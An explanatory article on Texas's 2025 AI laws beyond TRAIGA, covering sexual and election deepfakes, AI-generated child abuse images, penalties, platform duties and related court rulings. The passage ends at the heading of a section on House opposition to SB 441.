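# Texas AI laws of 2025 other than the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act

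## Which AI bills passed, failed or were vetoed in 2025

In its 2025 regular session, the Texas Legislature passed thirteen bills that bear on artificial intelligence (AI), not counting the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA, HB 149), the state's general AI law. Twelve became law. They cover sexual images made with AI, fraud and impersonation, and the use of AI by doctors, health insurers, and state and local government. Governor Greg Abbott vetoed the other, HB 449, at its author's request because a broader bill on the same subject had also passed. Other AI bills never reached him. The most contested was HB 366, which would have required a label on political advertisements containing faked images, sound or video.

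### How a Texas bill becomes law

The Legislature meets in regular session every two years. The 2025 session ran from January 14 to June 2, according to the Texas State Law Library's *New Laws from the 89th Legislature (2025)* (2025). A bill that has not passed by the last day fails, and its author has to file it again. The governor can also call special sessions on topics he chooses, as he did twice that summer.

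Bill numbers begin with HB for bills filed in the House and SB for those filed in the Senate. A committee in the chamber where a bill was filed considers it first. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and a bill that passes goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first can accept the changes or ask for a conference committee, a group from both chambers that writes a compromise. SB 441, on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), went to a conference committee. According to the certificates on its enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, the Senate passed the bill on March 18, the House amended it on May 27, and the Senate refused the amendments the next day. Both chambers adopted the conference text on May 31, two days before the session ended.

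The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. His deadline in 2025 was June 22 (MultiState, *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*, 2025).

Several of the 2025 laws create crimes. Chapter 12 of the Texas Penal Code sorts crimes into grades, and the grade fixes the range of punishment:

| Grade | Confinement | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
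| Class B misdemeanor | up to 180 days in jail | $2,000 |
| Class A misdemeanor | up to 1 year in jail | $4,000 |
| State jail felony | 180 days to 2 years | $10,000 |
| Third-degree felony | 2 to 10 years in prison | $10,000 |
| Second-degree felony | 2 to 20 years in prison | $10,000 |
| First-degree felony | 5 to 99 years, or life | $10,000 |

### What Texas law covered before 2025

In 2019 Texas enacted SB 751, which MultiState's *Texas AI Policy Overview* counts among the first state laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. The law makes it a crime to fabricate a deceptive video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result.

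Two laws followed in 2023. SB 1361 made it a crime to produce or distribute sexual deepfakes. The offense covered only videos created "with intent to deceive", as shown by the wording that the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 449* (2025) would have struck from the statute. MultiState describes the offense more broadly, as covering images as well as videos. The other law, HB 2700, dealt with computer-generated sexual images of children. It applied where the child was recognizable as an actual person and the maker had used that child's image, so it did not cover images of children who do not exist. The House passed it 145 to 1, according to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2700* (2023).

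A third 2023 law, HB 2060, set up an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to review state agencies' inventories of automated decision systems and assess whether the state needed an AI code of ethics. So by January 2025 Texas had narrow criminal laws on three kinds of fake media and a study of government AI, but no comparable AI rules for doctors or insurers.

### The bills that reached the governor

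The criminal bills drew almost no opposition. Nobody in either chamber voted against *S.B. No. 20*, on obscene images that appear to show children, or *S.B. No. 2373*, on financial fraud with AI-made media. One senator opposed the final text of *S.B. No. 1621*, which extends the laws on child sexual abuse material to depictions of computer-generated children, and one representative opposed the final text of *H.B. No. 581*, on age checks for tools that make sexual images.

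Opposition came mostly from the House and was mostly to bills that put duties or liability on someone other than a fraudster or an abuser. The House vote on *H.B. No. 3133*, on complaints to social media platforms, went from 122–0 to 119–19 after the Senate amended the bill. *H.B. No. 783*, which lets victims of online impersonation sue, lost 28 House votes at the last stage, and SB 441 lost 33. According to the enrolled bills, 13 House members voted against SB 815, on automated denials of health coverage, and six voted against *S.B. No. 1964*, on government AI. The closest vote was on *S.B. No. 1188*, but it is a poor measure of opinion on AI because the bill also regulates where providers store health records and how those records state a patient's sex.

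When a table cell lists two votes, the second is on the final text, as changed by the other chamber or a conference committee.

| Bill | Subject | House | Senate | Governor (2025) | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HB 449 | Sexual deepfakes: wider offense | 147–0, 134–1 | 31–0 | Vetoed June 22 | Never |
| HB 581 | Age checks for tools that make sexual images | 146–0, 133–1 | 31–0 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
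| HB 783 | Suits over online impersonation | 118–27, 102–28 | 27–4 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
| HB 3133 | Platform complaints about sexual deepfakes | 122–0, 119–19 | 29–2 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
| SB 20 | Obscene images appearing to show children | 139–0 | 31–0, 31–0 | Law by June 22 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
| SB 441 | Sexual deepfakes: crimes and civil claims | 104–36, 90–33 | 30–0, 31–0 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
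| SB 815 | Automated denials in health insurance | 116–13 | 30–0 | Law by June 22 | Sept. 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from Jan. 1, 2026 |
| SB 1188 | Health records; AI in diagnosis | 86–49 | 23–7, 23–8 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025; storage rules Jan. 1, 2026 |
| SB 1621 | Computer-generated child sexual abuse material | 139–0 | 31–0, 30–1 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
| SB 1964 | AI in state and local government | 104–6 | 31–0, 30–1 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |
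| SB 2373 | Financial fraud with AI-made media | 138–0 | 31–0, 31–0 | Signed June 20 | Sept. 1, 2025 |

The last two of the thirteen laws are HB 2818, which creates an AI division inside the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's central technology agency, and HB 3512, which requires AI training for many public employees. Abbott signed both on June 20, effective September 1, according to Gollwitzer's *Texas 89th Legislature* (2025). LegiScan's *TX SB1621* (2025) and LegiPlex (2025) also give June 20 as the signing date for SB 1621 and SB 2373. Industry Insider's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium* instead places four of the signings on Sunday, June 22, the day Abbott signed TRAIGA. The difference has no legal effect because the bills specify their own effective dates.

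The mix in Texas was fairly typical of the year. State legislatures considered 1,080 AI bills in 2025, and fewer than 11% became law, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). MultiState calls sexual deepfakes an easy target for lawmakers. But it found that Texas was the most active state on government's own use of AI.

### HB 449 and the bills that a similar one replaced

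HB 449 would have closed two gaps in the 2023 law on sexual deepfakes by extending the offense from videos to any visual depiction and dropping the requirement of an intent to deceive. Its author filed it on November 12, 2024 (LegiPlex, *Texas House Bill HB449*, 2025), and the House gave its final approval on May 28, 2025.

The Senate rejected the House's version of SB 441 that same day. If the conference committee had then failed, only HB 449 would have reached Abbott. The committee succeeded, and SB 441 contains HB 449's new definition word for word. It also adds an offense for threats, heavier offense grades in some cases, and civil claims. In his veto statement, which Gollwitzer quotes, Abbott gave the request of the bill's author as his reason for vetoing HB 449 and pointed to "more comprehensive approaches to this issue", naming SB 441. The veto also avoided a drafting problem, because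 the two bills rewrote the same subsection of the Penal Code in different words.

Other bills did not reach the governor. HB 4911 was identical to SB 1621, and a House subcommittee left it pending on April 15, according to LegiScan. The Senate had already passed SB 1621 and sent it to the House, so the House probably no longer needed its own copy. LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB2682* (2025) shows no votes on SB 2682, which had the same caption as HB 783. LegiPlex lists ten bills as related to HB 449, and only two of them, SB 441 and HB 3133, are among those that MultiState found on the governor's desk. TRAIGA replaced a stricter first version, HB 1709, which its author abandoned after industry objected.

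### HB 366 and the election deepfake law

HB 366 failed, and no equivalent bill passed. Dade Phelan, a Beaumont Republican and former House speaker, wrote HB 366 after a 2024 primary campaign in which his district received large numbers of mailers and advertisements full of false statements about him (Texas Tribune, 2025).

Unlike the 2019 law, which forbids certain videos, HB 366 would have required a disclosure. Phelan's *H.B. No. 366* limited the duty to officeholders, candidates and political committees that spend more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period. If their advertising contained an altered image, recording or video of a candidate or officeholder, it would have had to state that the event "did not occur in reality", according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The Texas Ethics Commission would have set the font, size and color of the disclosure. The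 bill exempted changes to brightness, contrast or color, as well as broadcasters, internet providers and sign owners. Omitting the disclosure would have been a Class A misdemeanor.

Phelan argued on the House floor that the label was nothing new, since Texas advertisements must already state who paid for them. He also said that when Donald Trump endorsed Phelan's primary opponent, some voters told Phelan they did not believe it. On this view, fake media does harm even when it fools nobody, because people stop trusting genuine reports too, and labeling the fakes helps them trust the rest.

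The opponents were mostly hardline conservatives, and they objected to the criminal penalty. FOX 4's *Political ad transparency bill passes Texas House* (2025) quotes Representative Nate Schatzline's prediction that officials would abuse the bill "to put people in jail for political speech". He also asked whether Phelan meant to stop grassroots organizations from criticizing politicians. Representative Andy Hopper said voters were informed enough to judge for themselves. Critics also warned of jail for silly memes, but that fear doesn't fit the text well, since a private person who posts a meme is not an officeholder, a candidate or a political committee. Schatzline's question is harder to dismiss because a grassroots group can be a political committee, the $100 threshold is low, and the penalty for a missing label was up to a year in jail.

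The House passed HB 366 on April 30 by 102 votes to 40, the Texas Tribune reported. BillTrack50's *TX HB366* (2025) and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* both list the Senate's receipt of the bill as the last action, with no committee referral. The bill died when the session ended on June 2.

The Senate's bill, SB 893, by Nathan Johnson, a Dallas Democrat, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Brenham Republican, would have amended the 2019 law directly. According to Texas Policy Research, it would have removed the 30-day limit, so that the offense applied at any time, and added a Class B misdemeanor for altered still images made to deceive voters. Clear labeling of an altered image would have been an affirmative defense, which the accused must raise and prove. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on March 24. The House referred it to its Elections Committee on April 9, and FastDemocracy (2025) lists no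 later action. The House also passed a bill on political deepfakes, but it stopped in the Senate.

HB 142, a bill with the same caption as HB 366, was filed on July 21, the first day of the summer's special session (Open States, *HB 142*, 2025). It did not advance past filing. The next regular session opens on January 12, 2027.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 campaigns

The 2026 elections tested the old law. In mid-January, Attorney General Ken Paxton posted a partly AI-made video of Senator John Cornyn, his Republican rival for the US Senate, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, as the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Cornyn's campaign later responded with an AI parody of the song "Love Shack".

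James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for that seat, became a regular target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI video of him reading out his old social media posts. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) noted that the video faked his reading of real posts. In June the group Citizens for Sanity depicted him in a dress, singing about transgender children. In September Paxton's campaign depicted him reading invented Bible passages, according to the San Antonio Current.

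Deepfake ads also appeared in state races. Over Labor Day weekend, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, posted one mocking Democratic candidates. On September 22, Freemon and Dial (2026) reported in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* that Vikki Goodwin, his Democratic opponent, had filed a criminal complaint against him over two AI attack ads.

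The 2019 law was weak against most of this, partly because it applies only in the 30 days before an election. For the November 3 election, that window opened on October 4, after Patrick had released his Labor Day advertisement and Goodwin had complained. Such advertisements are legal in Texas outside the window, according to KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026). It is less clear whether an older advertisement that stays online into October counts as "distributed" within the 30 days.

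The need to prove intent is a second obstacle. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* lists it among the law's limits, along with the restriction to video. A deepfake of a candidate singing in a dress is easy to defend as satire, but the video of Talarico's posts is a harder case because the words were his and only the performance was fake.

It is also uncertain whether the law covers federal races. FOX 26's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* states that the law covers only state races, which would exempt every advertisement in the Senate race. KEYT's article on the March video of Talarico mentions only the 30-day limit.

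SB 893, which failed, would have removed the 30-day limit, so a prosecutor could have considered Patrick's advertisement, though proving intent to deceive would still have been difficult. HB 366, which also failed, would have required Patrick, as a candidate and officeholder, to label any altered video of an opponent, regardless of intent or date. Neither bill would have kept the advertisements off the air if the campaigns had labeled them. KWBU reported that people tend to mistake AI advertisements for human-made ones, which supports requiring at least a label.

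### The federal moratorium

While Abbott was deciding on the 2025 bills, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. The US House had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the provision to fit the Byrd Rule, which keeps extraneous matter out of budget bills. His version replaced the ban with a financial penalty, under which states that regulated AI would lose money from a federal broadband program. Industry Insider reported that Texas's share of that program was $3.3 billion.

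Abbott signed anyway. In a statement on TRAIGA, he wrote that he was signing the bill "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say." He instructed executive agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement. The instruction refers to state AI rules in general, so its reasoning also applies to the other AI laws he signed that week.

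The condition never took effect because the US Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to strike it from the budget bill, which became law without it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and again tied some broadband money to those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not since passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws. The order also called for a federal bill that would not preempt state laws on child safety or on governments' own use of AI. Those exceptions fit SB 20, SB 1621 and SB 1964 well. The order lists no exception for sexual deepfakes of adults or AI in health insurance, so SB 815 and much of SB 441 would be more exposed to preemption under such a bill.

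## AI-generated sexual images of children

Two of the 2025 laws, SB 1621 and SB 20, make it a crime to possess or share AI-made sexual images of children who do not exist. SB 1621 covers images realistic enough to pass for a real child. SB 20 covers obscene images in any style, including cartoons. The First Amendment does not protect the sharing of obscene images, so the ban on sharing them is likely to survive a constitutional challenge. The laws are more vulnerable where they punish images that are not obscene, or people who keep obscene ones at home. In August 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of a charge against a man for keeping obscene AI images of children in his home.

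### The gap in the 2023 law

HB 2700, the 2023 law, did not cover images of invented children because it applied only to images that showed a recognizable child and were made using a picture of that child. No witness opposed the bill, according to a House analysis held by the Legislative Reference Library of Texas.

The law was also awkward to use when the child was real. In June 2024, a mother told a Senate committee about nude images of her daughter that someone had made with an app designed for the purpose (KERA News, 2024). Her daughter was easy to identify, but investigators often have only a picture. The law required police or prosecutors to "find an identifiable minor as a victim", according to the Texas Senate Committee on Criminal Justice's *Interim Charges Report to the Texas Senate* (2024). The committee recommended no longer requiring police or prosecutors to prove who the child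 is. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted that a national clearinghouse had received 4,700 reports of AI-made sexual images in 2023.

A rival bill in 2025 would have changed the "and" between HB 2700's two conditions to "or", but it still would not have covered images of entirely invented children. Senator Joan Huffman, a Houston Republican, went further with SB 1621. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1621* (2025) calls it a "delete-and-re-write" of the child pornography statute.

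Texas Scorecard reported that Senator Pete Flores wrote SB 20 with five other committee members from both parties, and that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick made it one of his priorities. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) dates its enactment to June 20. Since at least 2013, Texas had made it a second-degree felony to promote obscene images that a reasonable person could hardly tell from images of a child. SB 20's penalty for a first offense is lighter. The gap in the earlier law was possession, although the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 20* says the law did not adequately address either possessing or promoting such images.

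### What each law covers

SB 1621 puts sexual images of real children and of invented children under separate offenses. The real-child offense covers ordinary photographs and videos, as well as HB 2700's category of AI-altered pictures of a recognizable child. A man who uses AI to turn a girl's school photo into a sexual image therefore faces the same scale of penalties as a man who has photographs of actual abuse.

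The new offense covers a "depiction of a computer-generated child", meaning an image that appears to show a child under 18, was made with AI or other software, and is virtually indistinguishable from an actual child to a reasonable person.

For both offenses, the image must show sexual conduct. The Penal Code defines this to include real or simulated sexual acts and the "lewd exhibition" of the genitals, anus or female breast, so nudity alone is not enough. SB 1621 also extended a separate offense, which covers lewd images of children, clothed or unclothed, to realistic AI images.

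SB 20 covers any image, realistic or not, that appears to show a child in one of the sexual acts listed in the state's obscenity law. The image can be a photograph, a cartoon, an animation or the output of an AI tool, but it must be obscene. Prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity under SB 1621's two main offenses.

The required mental state also differs. Under SB 1621, prosecutors must prove that the accused intentionally or knowingly possessed the image, or accessed it in order to view it. They must then prove something about age:

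- For a real child, the accused knew or should have known that the child was under 18. The earlier law required actual knowledge.
- For a computer-generated child, the accused knew or should have known that the child appeared to be under 18, or believed that the child was real. The second alternative would catch someone who pays for images of real abuse and receives AI fakes.

SB 20 requires that the accused acted knowingly.

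Images of adults made to look younger don't fit these categories well. In June 2026 a federal jury in Missouri convicted a man who, according to the Justice Department (2026), had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as sexually abused minors. Texas's real-child offense requires a picture of the person as a child. If the website had used pictures of the women as adults, Texas law would treat the results as images of computer-generated children and apply the lighter penalties, even though the victims are real and recognizable.

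Both laws apply only if every element of the offense took place on or after September 1, 2025. It is less clear which law governs a person who made such images in August 2025 and still has them.

### Penalties

For SB 1621's offenses, the penalty for possession depends on the number of images. For SB 20's it does not. For a first offender, the grades are:

| Images possessed | Real or recognizable child | Computer-generated child | Obscene image under SB 20 |
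| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 9 | Third-degree felony | State jail felony | State jail felony |
| 10 to 49 | Second-degree felony | Third-degree felony | State jail felony |
| 50 or more | First-degree felony | Second-degree felony | State jail felony |

An image of a real child that shows a sexual assault is a first-degree felony however few images there are.

Suppose police find 12 sexual images of children on the hard drive of a man with no criminal record, and none shows the sexual assault of a real child. His sentencing range depends on whether the children are real and whether any of them is, or appears to be, under 10. The second row gives the prison ranges for 60 images.

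| Images | Real, all 10 or older | Real, at least one under 10 | Computer-generated, all appear 10 or older | Computer-generated, at least one appears under 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2–20 years | 5–99 years or life | 2–10 years | 2–20 years |
| 60 | 5–99 years or life | 15–99 years or life | 2–20 years | 5–99 years or life |

AI-generated images usually carry a penalty one grade lower than images of real children, but a large collection that includes an invented child who looks young can bring a life sentence.

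Earlier convictions raise the grade of the offense, much as larger numbers of images do. Under SB 1621, one earlier conviction raises possession of a few images to the grade for 10 to 49, and two raise it to the grade for 50 or more. The convictions that count include those for any offense that requires sex offender registration and any offense in the Penal Code's chapter on public indecency, which also covers prostitution. Under SB 20, one earlier conviction for a listed child pornography or obscenity offense makes the crime a third-degree felony, and two make it a second-degree felony.

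Staff of child-care centers and state-funded youth shelters face a minimum sentence of 25 years for images of real children and 10 years for computer-generated ones. The same minimums apply to anyone who displays the images in a school library.

Promoting images of computer-generated children is a third-degree felony. It becomes a second-degree felony if there are 10 or more images, if any child appears to be under 10, or if the accused has an earlier conviction. The grade for images of real children is uncertain because the Legislature passed two conflicting versions of the same subsection in 2025. SB 1621 makes the basic offense a second-degree felony, while HB 1778 makes it a first-degree felony. The Senate committee had asked lawmakers to remove the conflicts in this section. If a court cannot reconcile the two bills, Texas's rules for reading statutes give priority to the one with the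 later final vote. SB 1621 probably had the later vote, since HB 1778 has a much lower number in the session laws.

The enrolled text also allows prosecutors to combine charges under SB 20 and another law. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 20* (2025) includes a statement that they may use SB 20 or another law "but not both", but the enrolled text takes precedence. A judge can order sentences for several SB 20 convictions to run one after another.

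### The presumption that the child is real

Realistic AI images give defendants charged over images of real children a new argument, that the child never existed. SB 1621 therefore creates a rebuttable presumption in these cases that the child is real, which the defense can challenge with evidence that the image came from software. Prosecutors do not have to prove the child's identity. The man with 60 images would face 5 to 99 years or life if convicted over images of real children, and 2 to 20 years if convicted of the computer-generated offense. If prosecutors had charged both offenses, rebutting the presumption would not clear him.

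The presumption is open to challenge. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so under Texas's general rule a jury may accept a presumed fact but does not have to. The same rule requires prosecutors to prove the facts that give rise to a presumption, but SB 1621 does not name any such facts. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), its main ruling on virtual child pornography, the US Supreme Court also saw serious constitutional difficulties in making defendants prove that their images do not show real children.

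SB 1621's few defenses protect judges and police officers on duty, and school administrators who handle images while looking into a report about students. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1621* also lists a defense for genuine educational, medical and psychological purposes, but the enrolled law does not contain it. A researcher who tests whether an AI model will produce such images therefore has no defense in the statute. SB 20 has no defenses of its own.

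The last defense in SB 1621 is for a person no more than two years older than the child. Earlier law allowed this defense for images of real children. SB 1621 removed it for those images and added it for images of computer-generated children, who have no actual age to compare. An 18-year-old who keeps an explicit picture from his 17-year-old girlfriend can therefore no longer use this defense. Minors who exchange such images can face a separate, much milder charge, which starts at a fine. SB 1621 extended that charge to realistic AI images.

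### Training a model on children's pictures

According to the bill and amendment texts on the Texas Legislature's site, the version of SB 20 that the Senate first passed on March 12 covered only possessing and promoting images. The House added a second offense, and the Senate accepted the amendment on May 26. It is now a state jail felony to use an image of a real child "with the intent to train an artificial intelligence model" to produce child pornography.

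The picture can be innocent, such as a photo from a family's social media page. The model does not have to work or have produced anything. This lets police act before any illegal image exists, for example when someone adapts an open image model with photos of a neighbor's children. SB 1621 uses the term "child pornography" for images of both real and computer-generated children, so a model meant to produce images of invented children probably counts too.

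The offense requires intent, so a company that trains a general image model on billions of web pictures, some of them of children, does not commit it merely because users could misuse the model. The offense also does not cover a person who uploads a child's photo to a finished app, because that is not training, but SB 1621 covers the resulting image.

### The First Amendment cases

Five Supreme Court rulings limit when states can punish people over such images. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value as a whole. States can punish people who distribute obscene works, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who only possess them at home. The Court made an exception for sexual images of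 real children, allowing states to ban their distribution in 1982 even if they are not obscene, and their possession at home in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990).

In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court refused to extend that exception to images made without real children and struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show minors. It reasoned that the earlier rulings rested on the harm to the children in the pictures. The Court also rejected the government's arguments that abusers use virtual images to seduce children and that realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who have real images. Flores made an argument similar to the first at the SB 20 hearing, telling senators that such material is often used to groom children. He also cited the 1982 ruling, which concerned real children. Neither argument is needed to justify SB 20's ban on sharing, since the bill covers only obscene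 images.

SB 1621's computer-generated offense does need them, because it has no obscenity requirement. Its supporters can argue that it is narrower than the old federal ban, which also covered films with young-looking adult actors. They can also cite Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result in 2002 but left room for a new law if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real images. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the Court could not have imagined AI images on today's scale and should at least reconsider its reasons. The Supreme Court may one day agree, but lower courts have to follow the 2002 ruling, so for now Texas probably cannot enforce this offense against images that are not obscene. Many realistic images of child abuse would meet the *Miller* test, so prosecutors would be safer if they also charged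 defendants under SB 20 and proved obscenity.

The "should have known" standard is another weak point. When the Court upheld Ohio's possession ban in *Osborne*, Ohio required at least recklessness, which is harder to prove.

### United States v. Anderegg

Proving that an image is obscene may not be enough to convict someone of possessing it at home. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. They also charged him with distributing such images, sending them to a minor on Instagram and possessing them. The government conceded that the charged images did not show any actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three.

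The Seventh Circuit affirmed that decision on August 25, 2026. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote for the court that AI complicates the lines the Supreme Court has drawn but that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves." According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court found that earlier rulings had rejected every reason the government gave for punishing possession at home. One judge wrote separately that new Supreme Court guidance would help courts, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

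WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes the decision as a potential constitutional test for Texas law. The decision does not bind courts in Texas, which is in a different federal circuit, but those courts must follow the same Supreme Court rulings. If they interpret those rulings the same way, Texas could not use SB 20 or SB 1621 to punish a person merely for keeping obscene AI images of invented children at home.

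Prosecutors could still bring other charges. Both laws define "promote" to include manufacturing, so someone who generates images on his own computer could face a promotion charge even if he never shares them. The Seventh Circuit's decision left Anderegg's production charge in place, but the appeal concerned only possession, so the court did not rule on whether a person can be charged for making such images privately.

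### Comics, anime and art

SB 20 covers only obscene material, expressly including cartoons and animation, and applies to any figure that "appears to be" under 18. One objection is that it could reach manga, anime and serious art, where characters' ages are often unclear. But a work with serious artistic or literary value is not obscene, no matter how explicit a single page is.

Federal courts have accepted that line. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected an appeal by a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. According to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the court reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional.

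The answer protects a published graphic novel better than a single drawing on someone's phone, because the drawing is not part of a larger work that could supply the value. It also depends on a jury's view of community standards, which readers and booksellers cannot know in advance. A bookseller who guesses wrong risks a felony conviction, so some may stop stocking legal works.

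## Sexual deepfakes, and the duties of platforms and AI tools

Three of the 2025 laws deal with fake sexual images of real people, adults as well as children. SB 441 widens the crime of making or sharing such images, lets the people in them sue, and gives websites 72 hours to remove an image on request. HB 3133 sets complaint rules for the largest social media platforms. HB 581 requires age checks for AI tools that can make sexual images. The rules for AI tools are more likely to survive a court challenge than the removal rules. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but probably does not protect a company whose own software made the image.

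### The crime of making or sharing a sexual deepfake

The 2023 law, SB 1361, covered only videos that were made to deceive and that showed "the person's intimate parts exposed" or the person engaged in sexual conduct. A defendant could therefore argue that he had labeled the video as fake and deceived nobody, or that the computer-generated body was not the victim's.

The enrolled text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* removes both arguments. The offense now covers photographs and digital images as well as video, and it requires no intent to deceive. It expressly includes computer-generated intimate parts and another person's body presented as the victim's. A disclaimer or label is no defense. The image must still be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one, so the law doesn't cover a cartoon or a crude collage. It also doesn't cover a fake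 picture of someone in an ordinary swimsuit, because Texas defines intimate parts as naked ones.

Producing an image is enough to commit the offense. A man who makes a realistic nude of a coworker and keeps it on his phone commits it even if nobody else sees the image.

Consent counts only if the person depicted signed a written agreement in plain language that describes the image in general terms. If the image will go into a film or other audiovisual work, the agreement must also identify that work. Film studios can easily comply, but couples are less likely to put consent in writing. A man whose girlfriend tells him he may make such an image, but signs nothing, still commits a misdemeanor.

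SB 441 also makes it a crime to threaten to produce or distribute a deepfake in order to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate someone. The penalties rise if the accused has an earlier conviction under the same section or if the image shows a child:

| Conduct | First offense, adult depicted | Repeat offense, or child depicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing or distributing | Class A misdemeanor | Third-degree felony |
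| Threatening to do so | Class B misdemeanor | Class A misdemeanor |

The court must also order anyone convicted to pay restitution for psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The threat offense is probably broader than lawmakers intended. It refers to "deep fake media", which the law defines as a realistic fake of a real person doing something that did not happen. The definition does not mention nudity or sex. Read literally, the offense covers a threat to post a fake video of a shopkeeper insulting his customers, although posting that video would not violate this section. The section's heading mentions sexually explicit media, but under Texas law a heading does not limit a statute. A court might still read the offense narrowly because the surrounding provisions all concern sexual images.

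### The defense for AI developers

A company that offers an AI tool to the public has an affirmative defense if it both forbids illegal deepfakes in terms that users must acknowledge before getting access and takes technical steps to prevent them. The law gives four examples of these steps: training the tool to recognize such images, providing effective reporting tools, filtering the output, and filtering the training data.

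"Such as" introduces the list, which suggests that a company can choose among the four items. But "and" joins the last two, so a prosecutor could argue that a company needs all four. That reading would hurt a small developer who builds on someone else's open model and cannot filter data that another company has already used.

Few developers should need the defense in practice. The offense requires knowing production or distribution, and a company whose filter very rarely misses an image has not knowingly produced it. The defense matters more for a company that knows its tool regularly makes these images. Internet and cloud providers that merely transmit data have a separate defense, as do people who handle the images in police work, legal proceedings or reports of unlawful activity. Researchers who test whether a model will generate fake nude images of a real person have no separate defense.

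### Who can sue

A chapter of Texas's civil code already allowed suits over real intimate images shared without consent. SB 441 extends that chapter to artificial ones. The person depicted can sue anyone who produced, solicited, disclosed or promoted the image without consent. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended harm, that harm occurred, and that the defendant's conduct revealed the plaintiff's identity.

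The intent requirement makes the civil claim narrower than the crime. A student who makes a nude image of a classmate for his own amusement could be convicted, but he might defeat her lawsuit by persuading a jury that he never meant to hurt her.

Victims do not have to prove intent to harm against three kinds of business:

- the owner of a publicly accessible nudification application that produced the image, meaning an AI application designed and marketed mainly for making intimate images of recognizable people
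- the owner of a website or app who recklessly facilitates making or disclosing such images in exchange for payment
- a company that recklessly processes or facilitates those payments

Each is liable only if it knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person depicted had not consented. A nudification service that lets customers upload anyone's photo without asking about consent would have trouble denying that it was at least reckless.

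Victims can sue under a pseudonym, and the court must tell them this early in the case. Only the judge, the parties, their lawyers and people with a court order may know the real name, and the court must hold in contempt anyone who leaks it. Victims have ten years to sue, starting when they reasonably discover the image or turn 18, whichever is later. A girl who finds a fake of herself at 14 has until she is 28.

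### How the Legislature changed SB 441

Senator Juan "Chuy" Hinojosa filed SB 441 on November 21, 2024. For most of the session it contained only civil claims. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported that version before a House committee in Beller and Shelley's *SB 441, liability for explicit deepfakes*. Hinojosa had covered deepfake media in a separate bill, SB 442, which did not become law. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, SB 442 was meant to address gaps in state law.

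A Texas Senate floor amendment to *S.B. No. 441* introduced a duty to acknowledge removal requests within 24 hours. The House committee's draft kept that duty and added a duty to let people track their requests. On May 26, Representative Suleman Lalani, who carried the bill in the House, removed both duties with a floor amendment. His amendment also added the word "recklessly" to the claims against paid sites and payment processors, and deleted wording that would have helped a victim whose name came out only because a stranger posted it in response to the image.

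The next day Lalani added the whole criminal part, which the Texas Legislature records as a third-reading amendment.

The conference committee did not restore the 24-hour acknowledgment, and the final law keeps the House's main provisions. The committee did change the caption, the official description of a bill's subject. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note* (2025) shows that the House version's caption still mentioned only civil liability, although the bill now rewrote a crime. Two days later, the Board's *Criminal Justice Impact Statement* (2025) gave the new caption, on "criminal and civil liability". House members can challenge a bill whose caption gives too little notice of its subject, so correcting the caption was probably a main purpose of the conference.

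### Why about a quarter of the House voted no

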